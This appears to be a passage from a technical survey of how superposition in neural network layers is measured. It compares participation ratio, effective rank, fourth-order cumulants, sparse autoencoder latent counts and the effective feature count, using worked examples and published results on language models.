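| GPT-2 | 768 | Mixed English | 515 | 703 | 656 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | Mixed English | 1,670 | 2,252 | 2,327 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | Mixed English | 1,122 | 1,485 | 990 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | Chinese | 2,356 | 3,558 | 3,140 |
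| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | Code | 2,410 | 3,495 | 2,000 |

Wang and colleagues summarise their results as about 60% of the width for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In Qwen3-4B, however, the residual stream reaches only 39%, less than the attention output. In Qwen3-8B, the residual stream reaches 77% of the width on Chinese text but only 49% on code. Because the model is the same, the difference comes from which of its features vary on each kind of text.

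*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* measures PR in Llama 3 using centred activations at the last token of each sentence. With 483 sentences per language, the uncorrected PR cannot exceed 482, or 12% of the layer width of 4,096. The paper also compares layers using a tenth of the sentences, which lowers the limit to about 47. In that comparison, the uncorrected values are far below the corrected ones, but both rise towards the middle layers and then fall.

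Other papers define these measures differently, which makes their values hard to compare with those above. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) computes effective rank from singular values for each batch of tokens and averages the results, so the average cannot exceed the number of tokens in a batch. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) applies the PR formula to the energy of each MLP neuron's activations instead of to eigenvalues. By this measure, its two-billion-parameter variable-width model uses roughly 1,000 dimensions in the middle layers.

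The per-neuron version ignores correlations between neurons. For centred data, where a neuron's energy is its variance, the denominator contains only the squared diagonal entries of $C$, so the result is never lower than the ordinary PR. For the two neurons with variance 1 and covariance 0.8, it is 2 instead of 1.22.

### How a few directions lower the values

A single direction can reduce both measures drastically. Suppose a layer has 512 dimensions, with half of the variance along one direction and the other half spread evenly over the remaining 511. Then

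$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{1}{0.5^2+511\,(0.5/511)^2}\approx 4.0,\qquad \mathrm{erank}=\exp\!\big(\tfrac12\ln 2+\tfrac12\ln 1022\big)\approx 45.$$

More generally, if $k$ directions hold a share $s$ of the variance, their squared shares add up to at least $s^2/k$, so PR is at most $k/s^2$ no matter how many other directions there are.

Some trained models have spectra this uneven. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two principal directions account for 50–90% of the variance in models with very large activations in their middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B. By the formula above, PR in those layers is at most 8. Models whose activations grow more gradually from layer to layer need hundreds of directions to account for as much variance.

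Such a spectrum can still have a high effective rank if the calculation uses singular values. The next table compares the conventions for two worked examples.

| Spectrum | Width | PR | Effective rank, eigenvalues | Effective rank, singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the variance in one direction, the rest even | 512 | 4 | 45 | 468 |
| Eigenvalues proportional to $1/i^{0.75}$ | 4,096 | 316 | 1,630 | 3,630 |

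The exponent in the second row was chosen to give nearly the same effective rank as Llama's residual stream. Llama's real spectrum may have a different shape, but a spectrum can have an effective rank of 88% of the width and a PR of only 8% of the width.

Very large activations at a few tokens are one cause of such uneven spectra. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) studies these "massive activations", mainly in Qwen3-4B. Once they appear, they point in nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers, so their variance is concentrated along that direction.

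The tokens responsible can be rare. Suppose one token in a thousand has an activation vector 32 times as long as the others, always in the same direction. Variance depends on squared length, so these tokens contribute about as much variance as all the ordinary tokens combined ($0.001\times 32^2\approx 1$). In a layer of 512 neurons that is otherwise isotropic, they lower PR from 512 to about 4. Wang and colleagues' exclusion rule would remove these tokens, so their reported values mainly describe ordinary tokens.

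*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) defines outlier dimensions as dimensions of the last layer with extreme values on most inputs, not just at particular tokens. Their effect on PR depends heavily on centring. Suppose 512 uncorrelated neurons each have variance 1, and one has a mean of 100 while the rest have a mean of 0. PR is 512 with centring and 1.1 without it. If the extreme values also vary a lot between inputs, PR stays low even after centring. The paper finds that outlier dimensions help models predict frequent words, so removing them before calculating PR would discard something the model uses.

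Low values can also arise without extreme activations, because common features usually vary more than rare ones. In the earlier example of 50,000 features with variances proportional to $1/i$, PR was only 69 in a layer of 512 neurons. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that the eigenvalues of language-model activations also follow a power law.

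### What high and low values leave open

A value near the width does not show superposition. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B could have an effective rank of 3,611 with either 4,096 perpendicular features of somewhat unequal variance or hundreds of thousands of overlapping ones. An untrained network can also score highly. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) trained a randomly initialised model on time series and found that its hidden states were nearly isotropic at the start, and that their effective rank fell rapidly as training began.

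A low value doesn't rule out superposition either. In the example with a PR of 4, the other 511 dimensions could contain 51,100 overlapping sparse features.

Directions with little variance can strongly affect a model's output. *Spectral Lens* (2026), which uses spectra to diagnose training, treats the activation spectrum as a measurement of represented variance. Li and colleagues tested the difference between variance and importance by deleting principal directions and measuring accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions.

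| Directions kept | Pythia-1B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.838 | 0.970 |
| All except the top 50 | 0.835 | 0.970 |
| Only the top 50 | 0.318 | 0.308 |
| Only the top 10 | 0.225 | 0.155 |

Guessing would give 0.25. The 50 directions with the most variance were neither necessary nor sufficient for this task. The evidence that they were not sufficient is weaker, because deleting thousands of other directions may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the information those directions contain. Removing the top 50 is a much smaller change, and it had almost no effect. A measure dominated by the top directions would therefore miss most of what these models use to answer the questions.

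### What the measures are useful for

PR and effective rank are more useful for comparisons than for counting features, provided that the formula, the kind of input and the sample size stay the same. One such comparison is the rise and fall across Llama 3's layers. *In Machina N400* (2025) found that in the language model Phi-2, sentences with a semantic violation had a higher PR than control sentences in the first six of 32 layers and a slightly lower one after layer 12. The largest early difference was 1.9 dimensions, small enough that unequal samples or a few unusual sentences could affect the result.

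The measures can also reveal changes during training that the loss does not. Li and colleagues computed effective rank from eigenvalues at successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. They used the last layer's activations at the final token of 15,000 web texts and assumed centred data. Effective rank fell sharply, then rose two- to threefold, then fell again, while the loss decreased almost steadily. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports the same sequence in a dimension measure for Pythia-1.4B, using 96 documents.

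A model can learn to distinguish more classes during the final fall in effective rank. Li and colleagues reproduced this fall in a toy model that had to distinguish more classes than it had dimensions, with some classes more common than others. As effective rank fell, the rarer classes separated into their own clusters. The final fall disappeared when the researchers made all classes equally common or gave the model enough dimensions for all of them.

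In other cases, a fall in effective rank does accompany a loss of ability. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* also retrained a 28-layer language model on time series. The model's effective rank on text inputs fell from about 165 to about 25, and it became worse at predicting text. Interpreting a change in effective rank therefore requires measuring performance separately.

A third use is finding directions that a layer hardly uses. Setting a layer's activations to zero lowers the model's performance, and Wang and colleagues measured how much of that loss they could recover by keeping only the activations' projection onto the top principal directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, recovering 99% of the loss took only 39.1% of the dimensions for the attention output, but 95.3% for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream.

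Many latents in a large SAE dictionary are dead, meaning here that they never activate over 10 million tokens. Wang and colleagues found more dead latents where effective rank was lower. In one comparison at layer 15, between SAEs with 32,768 latents and 64 active per token, 55% of latents were dead for the attention output and 8% for the residual stream.

Starting the dictionary directions inside the 768 directions with the most variance, instead of at random in the whole space, reduced the average number of dead latents for the attention output from about 16,000 to 4, with 50 active latents per token. This intervention is better evidence than the correlation is that the initial directions contribute to dead latents.

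However, effective rank doesn't fully predict how many latents die. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have nearly the same effective rank (3,611 and 3,634), but with 32 active latents per token, 46% of latents were dead at layer 15 and only 0.3% at layer 23.

### Similarity scores from raw activations

Superposition can also lower two similarity scores, representational similarity analysis (RSA) and linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). RSA measures how similar a network's activations are for every pair of inputs, then correlates these similarities with those from a second network. Linear CKA compares the same kind of similarities after centring.

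For uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1, and a large number of inputs, Liu and colleagues show that both scores approach

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(G_a^2)\operatorname{tr}(G_b^2)}},\qquad G=W^{\top}W,$$

where $a$ and $b$ denote the two networks. Each matrix $G$ contains the inner products between one network's feature directions.

Suppose both networks have $m$ neurons and the same $n$ features, with independent random directions of length 1. The diagonal entries of both matrices are 1, so they contribute $n$ to the numerator. The other entries are overlaps between different features. Those in one network are unrelated to those in the other, so their products average to zero. The denominator is about $n+n(n-1)/m$, from the earlier calculation of PR for random directions. The expected score is therefore

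$$\frac{n}{n+n(n-1)/m}=\frac{m}{n+m-1},$$

or about $m/n$ when features greatly outnumber neurons. It equals the PR for random directions divided by $n$. The score is low because the overlaps differ, even though both networks represent exactly the same features.

The same calculation explains how two networks that share fewer features can score higher. If each network has $l$ features and a fraction $u$ of them are shared, only the shared features contribute to the numerator. The expected score is then approximately

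$$u\,\sqrt{\frac{m_a}{l+m_a}\cdot\frac{m_b}{l+m_b}}.$$

A network with 1,000 features and 450 neurons has an expected score of 0.20 when compared with a network that has the same 1,000 features in 150 neurons. Its expected score is higher, at 0.22, when compared with a 450-neuron network that shares only 700 of its features. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations with 1,000 features per network and widths similar to these.

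These results assume that the two arrangements are independent. Networks with similar architectures and training data may arrange their features similarly, which would raise the score. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained pairs of small models to compress and recover 1,024 known features, with 32 or 64 active at a time. Linear regression between the two models' activations became less accurate as compression increased, but regression from one model's recovered features to the other's activations remained nearly perfect as long as there were enough neurons to recover the features.

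They then tested pretrained vision models from the DINO and CLIP families on 50,000 images. For each of 630 pairs of layers, they trained SAEs with twice as many latents as neurons and 64 active latents per image. They used linear maps to predict one model's activations from either the other model's activations or that model's latents. On held-out images, the latents predicted better for most pairs.

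This is consistent with superposition, but the latents had two advantages, either of which could improve the prediction without superposition. The researchers trained the SAEs jointly so that each model's latents could reconstruct the other model's activations as well as its own, and the regression from latents had twice as many inputs as the regression from raw activations. They also used regression instead of RSA or CKA, so they didn't test whether those scores fall to $m/n$ in pretrained models.

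## How do dictionary-based counts exceed the number of neurons?

Dictionary-based counts can exceed the layer width $m$ because they summarise a longer list of numbers than covariance-based measures do. The covariance of 512 neurons has only 512 eigenvalues, whereas an SAE with 20,000 latents gives 20,000 activations to count. For a count above $m$ to reflect real features, the layer's activations must contain evidence of more than $m$ directions in statistics that the covariance omits.

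### What the covariance omits

Suppose that each of the pentagon's five features is 1 on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, and 0 otherwise. On 95.1% of inputs, no feature is active and the activation vector is zero. On 4.8%, exactly one feature is active and the vector is one of the five feature directions. Two or more features are active on only about 0.1% of inputs. If the active values vary, the single-feature points lie along five rays from the origin. A Gaussian with the same covariance also has a PR of 2, but its points spread equally in all directions.

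Excess kurtosis is a common measure of this kind of difference. For a variable $x$ with mean 0, it is $\mathbb{E}[x^4]/\operatorname{Var}(x)^2 - 3$. It is zero for a Gaussian and positive for a variable that is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that excess kurtosis is positive for a standard model of sparse features, in which each feature is zero except on a random fraction of inputs, where its value is Gaussian.

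The simplest case is one neuron that adds up $n$ independent features. Let each feature be $+1$ with probability $p/2$, $-1$ with probability $p/2$, and 0 otherwise, so that its variance and its average fourth power are both $p$. The fourth cumulant, $\mathbb{E}[x^4]-3\operatorname{Var}(x)^2$, adds up over independent variables just as variance does. The neuron's excess kurtosis is therefore

$$\frac{n(p-3p^2)}{(np)^2}=\frac{1/p-3}{n}.$$

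Rescaling the neuron doesn't change its excess kurtosis, which allows a comparison at fixed variance. For $p = 0.01$, the excess kurtosis is 97 with one feature, 9.7 with ten and 0.97 with a hundred.

The average number of active features is $np$, and for rare features the excess kurtosis is close to $1/(np)$. It shrinks as more features are active together, because a sum of many independent contributions approaches a Gaussian. With 2,000 features and 20 active on average, the excess kurtosis is 0.0485. An estimate from $T$ inputs has a standard error of about $\sqrt{24/T}$ when the data are nearly Gaussian, so it takes about 41,000 inputs for this value to be two standard errors above zero.

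One neuron's excess kurtosis doesn't determine the number of features, however. A hundred features, each active on 1% of inputs, give an excess kurtosis of 0.97, and a thousand features, each active on 0.1% of inputs, give 0.997. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing several neurons.

### Separating more directions than neurons

The fourth cumulant has a version for several neurons, just as variance has the covariance matrix. For activations with mean 0, it is a table with four indices:

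$$Q_{abcd}=\mathbb{E}[h_ah_bh_ch_d]-C_{ab}C_{cd}-C_{ac}C_{bd}-C_{ad}C_{bc}.$$

If the features are independent and feature $i$ has fourth cumulant $c_i$, then

$$Q_{abcd}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,W_{ai}W_{bi}W_{ci}W_{di}.$$

*Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) states this result for features of variance 1 and shows that independent Gaussian noise does not change the table. Gaussian features also contribute nothing to the table, because their fourth cumulants are zero.

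This table can be used to count more than $m$ features if it is arranged as a matrix with one row for each pair of neurons $(a,b)$ and one column for each pair $(c,d)$. The matrix is then $\sum_i c_i u_iu_i^{\top}$, where $u_i$ lists the products $W_{ai}W_{bi}$ over all pairs. This has the same form as the covariance of uncorrelated features, but the vectors $u_i$ lie in a space of $m(m+1)/2$ dimensions instead of $m$. The rank can therefore be as high as $m(m+1)/2$, which is 131,328 for 512 neurons. Up to this limit, the rank equals the number of non-Gaussian features for almost any choice of directions.

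In a plane, the fourth-order table has rank at most 3. Two perpendicular sparse features give rank 2, and the five features in the pentagon give rank 3. The table therefore distinguishes these two layers, which have identical covariance, and shows that the pentagon layer has at least three features, although it has five.

Independent component analysis (ICA) estimates the directions themselves by looking for independent sources behind mixed measurements. Its overcomplete form allows more sources than measured variables. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, cite a theorem that applies to any number of sources, provided none is Gaussian. Under this theorem, the full distribution of the data determines every direction, up to order and scale, if and only if no two directions lie on the same line.

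Wang and Seigal extend the theory to the case with one Gaussian source, which can represent noise. They show that the second and fourth cumulants determine up to $m(m-1)/2$ directions, except for special arrangements, where $m$ is the number of neurons. This limit exceeds $m$ when there are at least four neurons, and for 512 neurons it is 130,816.

These theorems assume independent features and exact knowledge of the statistics, neither of which is available for a trained network. The fourth-order table is also very large, with about $10^{13}$ distinct entries for 4,096 neurons.

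Low-order statistics may not reveal the directions of symmetrically arranged features. The pentagon's rays lie on five lines that are 36° apart. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies $q$ independent sources on equally spaced lines in a plane, each with a distribution symmetric around zero. No cumulant of order below $2q$ changes when all the lines rotate together, so for five such features the cumulants up to order nine are the same at every rotation. If the pentagon's features are non-negative instead, the fifth cumulant is the first that depends on the rotation, because the five directions' contributions to the third cancel and the fourth is the same in every direction.

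Xiao and colleagues consider ten sources whose common distribution has an excess kurtosis of 4. Every projection of the data has an excess kurtosis of 0.6, so the data are visibly non-Gaussian. They calculate that estimating the rotation to within 4.5° with 75% reliability still takes at least 60 million observations, even when everything else is known.

Very sparse features are much easier to locate. The sources in that example have smooth distributions and are almost never exactly zero, so all ten mix in every observation. In the on-off pentagon, about 48 of 1,000 inputs have exactly one active feature. Those points lie exactly on the five directions, so the directions can be found without computing high-order cumulants.

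### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

ICA and SAEs both rely on this non-Gaussian shape. Standard ICA first rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, which raises PR to its maximum and removes all the information in the covariance spectrum. It then rotates the axes until the coordinates are as non-Gaussian as possible. With $m$ neurons there are only $m$ axes to rotate, so standard ICA can't find more than $m$ directions.

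SAEs find non-Gaussian directions even though they aren't trained to. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared directions in the language models GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. The dictionary directions of public SAEs were substantially less Gaussian than random directions, and ICA directions were even less Gaussian.

A layer in superposition would produce the first of these differences. Suppose 512 neurons hold 5,120 of the $\pm1$ features in random directions, with ten active on average. The excess kurtosis of the activations is about 0.30 along a random direction, where many features contribute similar amounts. It is about 4.45 along a feature's own direction, where that feature contributes much more than the others. The contrast weakens as features are added. With 51,200 features and still ten active on average, the excess kurtosis is 0.30 along a random direction and 0.79 along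 a feature's own.

An SAE can learn more than $m$ directions because its training objective doesn't require them to be perpendicular. In the standard form, training minimises

$$\Big\lVert h-\sum_{k=1}^{K}z_kd_k\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}z_k,\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),$$

averaged over inputs. The $d_k$ are dictionary directions of length 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Many SAEs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input.

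The first term alone can't reveal the pentagon, because four latents, pointing in the positive and negative directions of each neuron, rebuild every point in the plane exactly. The penalty distinguishes them from five latents along the feature directions. When a single feature is active with value 1, the total activation is 1 with the five-latent dictionary. With the four axis latents, it is $|h_1|+|h_2|$, which averages 1.26 over the five feature directions.

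The table extends this comparison to points spread evenly around a circle, which have no features to find. It gives the lowest total activation that exactly rebuilds a point at distance 1, averaged over points. The latents are evenly spaced, with one along the first feature's direction.

| Latents | Points on five rays | Points around a circle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
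| 10 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

For the five rays, the total stops falling at five latents, but for the circle it keeps falling as the dictionary grows. The penalty therefore favours extra latents even when there are no separate features.

The encoder also has to activate the right latent. With feature directions $w_i$, the pentagon needs only

$$z_i=1.447\;\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{\top}h-0.309).$$

When one feature is active, the reading along its own direction is 1, the readings along its two neighbours are 0.309, and the readings along the other two are $-0.809$. The threshold removes the neighbours' readings, and the factor 1.447 scales the active feature's reading back to 1. Because this encoder is nonlinear, the limit on the rank of a linear image doesn't apply to its latents.

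The encoder fails when two non-neighbouring features are active. Their directions add up to 0.618 times the direction of the feature between them, so the encoder outputs that feature and misses both active ones. This happens on about 0.05% of inputs when each feature is active on 1%.

SAEs can also separate two features that point in opposite directions, such as heads and tails, which ICA cannot do. The two features lie on the same line, and ICA treats their difference as a single source. An SAE's latents are non-negative, so it can give each feature its own latent.

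### Live latents

The simplest count from an SAE is the number of live latents, those that are ever active. It can be as high as $K$. It depends on how many inputs the researcher checks, because a latent that is rarely active may not activate on any input in a small sample.

The threshold for counting a latent as dead varies widely between papers. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) counts a latent as dead during training after 2,000 examples without activating, while *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses a window of 5 million activation vectors. A latent active on one input in 100,000 has a 2% chance of activating in the first window, but would activate about 50 times in the second.

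The count also depends on the size of the dictionary. *ELROND* (2026) trained SAEs of six sizes on the same 50,000 vectors, with 32 latents active per vector. The vectors were gradients from an image-generating model, not activations, but the counting problem is the same. The count included every latent that was active on at least one vector.

| Dictionary size | Active latents | Active latents per input dimension |
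|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 0.73 |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 1.09 |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 1.54 |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 2.19 |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 3.19 |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 4.51 |

The vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and the count falls below or above that number depending on the dictionary. Each doubling of the dictionary's size raises the count by 40–50%, with no sign of levelling off.

### The effective feature count

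Counting live latents gives a latent that is active once the same weight as one that is active on every input. The effective feature count, $F$, gives more weight to latents that are used more. (This $F$ is unrelated to the frame operator.) *Superposition as Lossy Compression* defines it from each latent's share of the total activation over $T$ inputs:

$$p_k=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}z_{k,t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}z_{j,t}},\qquad F=\exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k\Big).$$

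This is the formula for effective rank with activation shares in place of eigenvalue shares. $F$ ranges from 1, when a single latent has all the activation, to $K$, when all latents have equal shares. Multiplying every latent by the same number leaves $F$ unchanged. The paper measures superposition as $F/m$, the number of effective features per neuron, and treats a value above 1 as superposition.

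If the pentagon's SAE has five latents with equal use, each share is $1/5$, so

$$F=e^{\ln 5}=5\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{F}{m}=\frac52=2.5.$$

If one of the five latents has four times as much total activation as each of the others, its share is $1/2$ and the other four have shares of $1/8$ each. The entropy is then $\tfrac12\ln 2+\tfrac12\ln 8=\ln 4$, so $F=4$ and $F/m=2$, although all five latents are still live.

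The shares use activation rather than its square to match the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to total activation. The researchers also considered using the lengths of the SAE's weight vectors, but a latent can have a long weight vector and never activate.

$F$ and PR can differ greatly in the same layer. In the earlier example of 50,000 features with variances proportional to $1/i$, a layer of 512 neurons had a PR of 69. Suppose these are rare on-off features that all take the same value when active, and a perfect SAE gives each its own latent. The activation shares are then also nearly proportional to $1/i$, and $F$ is about 1,900, or 3.8 per neuron. $F$ is larger because its entropy formula gives the long tail of rare features more weight than PR does, and because it is computed from 50,000 shares instead of 512 eigenvalues.

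The small language model Pythia-70M shows a similar gap between live latents and $F$. Its layers are 512 wide, and the SAEs have 32,768 latents. For one MLP layer, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports 21,000 live latents but an $F$ of 5,600, which is about 11 features per neuron. Elsewhere the paper gives a peak $F$ of 10,000 for the same layer, or about 20 per neuron.

$F$ is better understood as the number of equally used latents that would have the same entropy as the actual latents. The paper interprets it as the minimum number of neurons that could hold the features without interference, but this doesn't follow from the definition. For example, four independent features whose latents have activation shares of $10/13$, $1/13$, $1/13$ and $1/13$ have an $F$ of 2.21, but storing them in perpendicular directions takes four neurons. The paper's interpretation relies on Shannon's source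 coding theorem, which concerns the average length of a message that identifies one item at a time, not the number of dimensions needed to hold several values at once.

### Recoverable features per dimension

Neither live latents nor $F$ measures whether the features can be read back accurately. The packing degree, the number of recoverable features per neuron, does, but it requires knowing the true feature values. Shi and colleagues score each feature by the share of its variance that a decoder $\psi$ accounts for:

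$$R_i^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i-\psi(h)_i)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(f_i)}.$$

A single decoder must achieve $R_i^2\ge 1-\varepsilon$ on every feature counted. The researcher chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$ and the class of decoders.

For the on-off pentagon with features active on 1% of inputs, the ReLU encoder above has an $R^2$ of about 0.97 for every feature, while the best linear decoder reaches only 0.4. With a required $R^2$ of 0.9, the packing degree is 2.5 if the allowed decoders include the ReLU one and 0 if they must be linear. A decoder built for on-off features can do even better by looking up each activation in a list of those produced by the 32 possible feature combinations. The only two combinations that produce the same activation are all five features active and none active.

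Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study how the width needed to store $n$ features depends on the decoder. They require the decoder to recover every feature to within a fixed error on every input with at most $k$ active features. A nonlinear decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation by minimising the total size of the feature values needs a width of order $k\log(n/k)$. For linear decoders, a width of order $k^2\log n$ is enough, and a width of at least order $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ is necessary.

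With $n = 51{,}200$ features and $k = 20$ active, $k\ln(n/k)$ is 157 and $k^2\ln n$ is about 4,300. The widths also depend on constant factors that these expressions omit, but the gap between them grows as more features are active. When $k$ is fixed, both kinds of decoder allow the number of features to grow exponentially with the width.

Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear decoder, as in an SAE's encoder, doesn't substantially increase the number of features it can recover if it must succeed even on the worst combination of active features. This is compatible with the earlier result from *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, in which a threshold decoder handles up to order $m/\log n$ active features, because that result holds with high probability when the active features are random. The number of recoverable features therefore also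 depends on whether rare failures are acceptable.

### The participation ratio of feature lengths

The PR formula itself can give a count above the width if it uses a different list. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore apply it to the squared lengths of the feature directions in a toy model:

$$r=\frac{\big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert w_i\rVert^2\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert w_i\rVert^4}.$$

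If some directions have equal length and the rest are zero, $r$ is the number of nonzero directions. In one set of experiments with 10,000 features, 50 of them active on average, $r$ exceeded the width $m$ at every width tested. In narrow models, some features had directions of substantial length and the others had directions of almost zero length, even though all the features were equally frequent. As the width increased, $r$ rose until the model represented all 10,000 features, and $r/m$ was highest around the width where this happened.

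They explain why $r$ always exceeds $m$ by starting with a model that stores $m$ features in perpendicular directions and ignores the rest. Adding one more feature opposite an existing one reduces the error whenever the new feature is active, which has probability $p$. It causes interference only when both features are active, which has probability $p^2$. In these experiments $p$ is 0.005 and active values are uniform between 0 and 2, so the reduction in error is about 200 times the error added by interference. Representing only $m$ features is therefore never optimal when features are this sparse.

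The relation between $r$ and the ordinary PR is simple when the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Both come from the matrix of inner products $G=W^{\top}W$, whose nonzero eigenvalues are those of the covariance. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths, so

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_iG_{ii}\big)^2}{\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}^2},\qquad r=\frac{\big(\sum_iG_{ii}\big)^2}{\sum_iG_{ii}^2}.$$

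PR and $r$ have the same numerator, but only PR's denominator includes the squared overlaps between different features. For the pentagon, the squared lengths contribute 5 to PR's denominator and the overlaps contribute 7.5, so PR is $25/12.5=2$ and $r$ is $25/5=5$.

Each count can be no larger than the number of entries in its list:

| Count | What the list contains | Maximum | Value for the pentagon |
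|---|---|---|---|
| PR or effective rank of the layer | Eigenvalues of the covariance | $m$ | 2 |
| Live latents | SAE latents | $K$ | 5 |
| $F$ | Shares of total latent activation | $K$ | 5 |
| $r$ | Squared lengths of feature directions | $n$ | 5 |
| Recoverable features | Features that a decoder reads accurately | $n$ | 5 or 0, depending on the decoder |

The SAE values assume one equally used latent per feature.

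Because $r$ ignores overlaps, it can't show whether features are recoverable. Five features that point in the same direction also have an $r$ of 5, although the layer holds only their sum. In the toy models, training discourages such arrangements because the loss penalises errors in reconstructing the features.

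## Does a dictionary count above the width show superposition?

A dictionary count above the width does not by itself show superposition. An SAE can use many more latents than a layer has neurons even if the activations contain no separate features. The effective feature count $F$ can also fall below the width even when a layer holds far more recoverable features than neurons. Researchers have tested such counts on small networks whose features they know or can bound, and compared SAEs with several kinds of random baseline.

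### Tests on small networks

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* describes 100 SAEs, one for each of the toy models mentioned earlier. Each toy model compresses 20 features into five neurons, and each SAE has 40 latents. $F$, calculated from the SAEs' latents, correlated at 0.94 with reference values from the toy models' weights. The correlation was stable over a wide range of settings but weakened at the extremes, for example when a very strong sparsity penalty suppressed features.

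$F$ therefore follows the amount of superposition across these models. The test doesn't show that $F$'s values are the right size, because a correlation stays the same if every value doubles. Doubling would raise a layer's measured value from 0.8 features per neuron, which counts as no superposition, to 1.6.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether $F$ keeps growing with the dictionary. They used networks with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three small tasks, each with its own four input bits. A code in the input selected one task, and the network had to tell whether that task's bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The researchers trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on the hidden layer. $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew when the L1 penalty (the penalty on total latent activation) was 0.1 or more, but kept growing over the whole range when the penalty was 0.01.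 The researchers attribute this growth to feature splitting, in which several latents divide one feature between them. A penalty of 10 suppressed features entirely.

These tasks are small enough to limit the number of meaningful features, so if $F$ grows without bound, the penalty is clearly too weak. No such limit is known for a language model. A researcher could choose a penalty at which $F$ levels off, but that penalty might also be suppressing real features.

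The third test used transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, some compiled directly from programs and others trained from scratch. The researchers then compressed the models' activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The compiled reversal model started with 45 dimensions and about 0.3 effective features per dimension. This ratio rose to about 1 as the number of dimensions fell, with $F$ near 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. Further compression lowered $F$ along with the width, and the models eventually stopped working.

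The SAEs in this test had 100 latents, so the dictionary was large enough for $F$ to exceed the width. $F$ stayed within the width, which is evidence that it doesn't rise above the width automatically. The researchers think superposition didn't appear because these tasks use most of their features on every input, so superposition would cause too much interference.

For the language model Pythia-70M, there is no known answer to check $F$ against. The paper gives the two values mentioned earlier for one of the model's MLP layers, 5,600 in the text and 10,000 in a figure caption. Both are far above the width of 512, but one is almost twice the other. The researchers found that $F$ stopped changing after about 20,000 samples. They used only one dictionary size for this model, so they didn't test whether $F$ would also level off as the dictionary grew.

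### How one feature can become many latents

The researcher chooses the number of latents, $K$, and $F$ cannot exceed it. There can therefore be at most $K/m$ effective features per neuron, which is 8 in the toy models and 64 in Pythia-70M. The higher value for Pythia-70M, about 20, would have been impossible with a dictionary only 16 times the layer's width.

Even without any splitting, $F$ can be twice the true number of features. Suppose each of $m$ neurons carries one independent quantity, spread symmetrically around zero. SAE latents can't be negative, so the SAE needs two per neuron, one for positive values and one for negative values. If all the neurons vary equally, these $2m$ latents have equal shares of the activation and $F = 2m$. The layer then appears to have two features per neuron, although each feature has its own neuron and there is no superposition. $F$ would also be $2m$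 if each neuron instead stored two rare features with opposite signs, which would be superposition.

Feature splitting has a simple effect on $F$. Suppose latent $i$, with share $p_i$ of the total activation, splits into $s_i$ equally used latents that each cover different inputs. Each share $p_i$ becomes $s_i$ shares of $p_i/s_i$, which adds $p_i\ln s_i$ to the entropy. Therefore

$$F_{\text{after}} = F_{\text{before}}\,\exp\Big(\sum_i p_i\ln s_i\Big).$$

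If every latent splits into ten, $F$ becomes ten times as large. If only latents that together have 10% of the activation split this way, $F$ rises by just 26%. $F$ is therefore less sensitive to the splitting of rarely used latents than the number of live latents is, but splitting the most used ones still inflates $F$ greatly.

Shi and colleagues list dictionaries released in 2024 with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the latter were live. They treat these numbers as sizes of fitted dictionaries, not as feature counts. They also cite a warning in Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, that many latents probably overlap and that finding 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features.

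Some methods are less sensitive to the number of components available, including one from Shi and colleagues that decomposes a network's weights instead of its activations. In a four-layer language model, about 6,500 to 7,000 components stayed live when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times its usual value. In the same comparison, the number of live latents in transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a sublayer's output from its input, increased with dictionary size. Components of the weights aren't features in the sense used here, so counting them doesn't directly measure superposition.

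### Curved features

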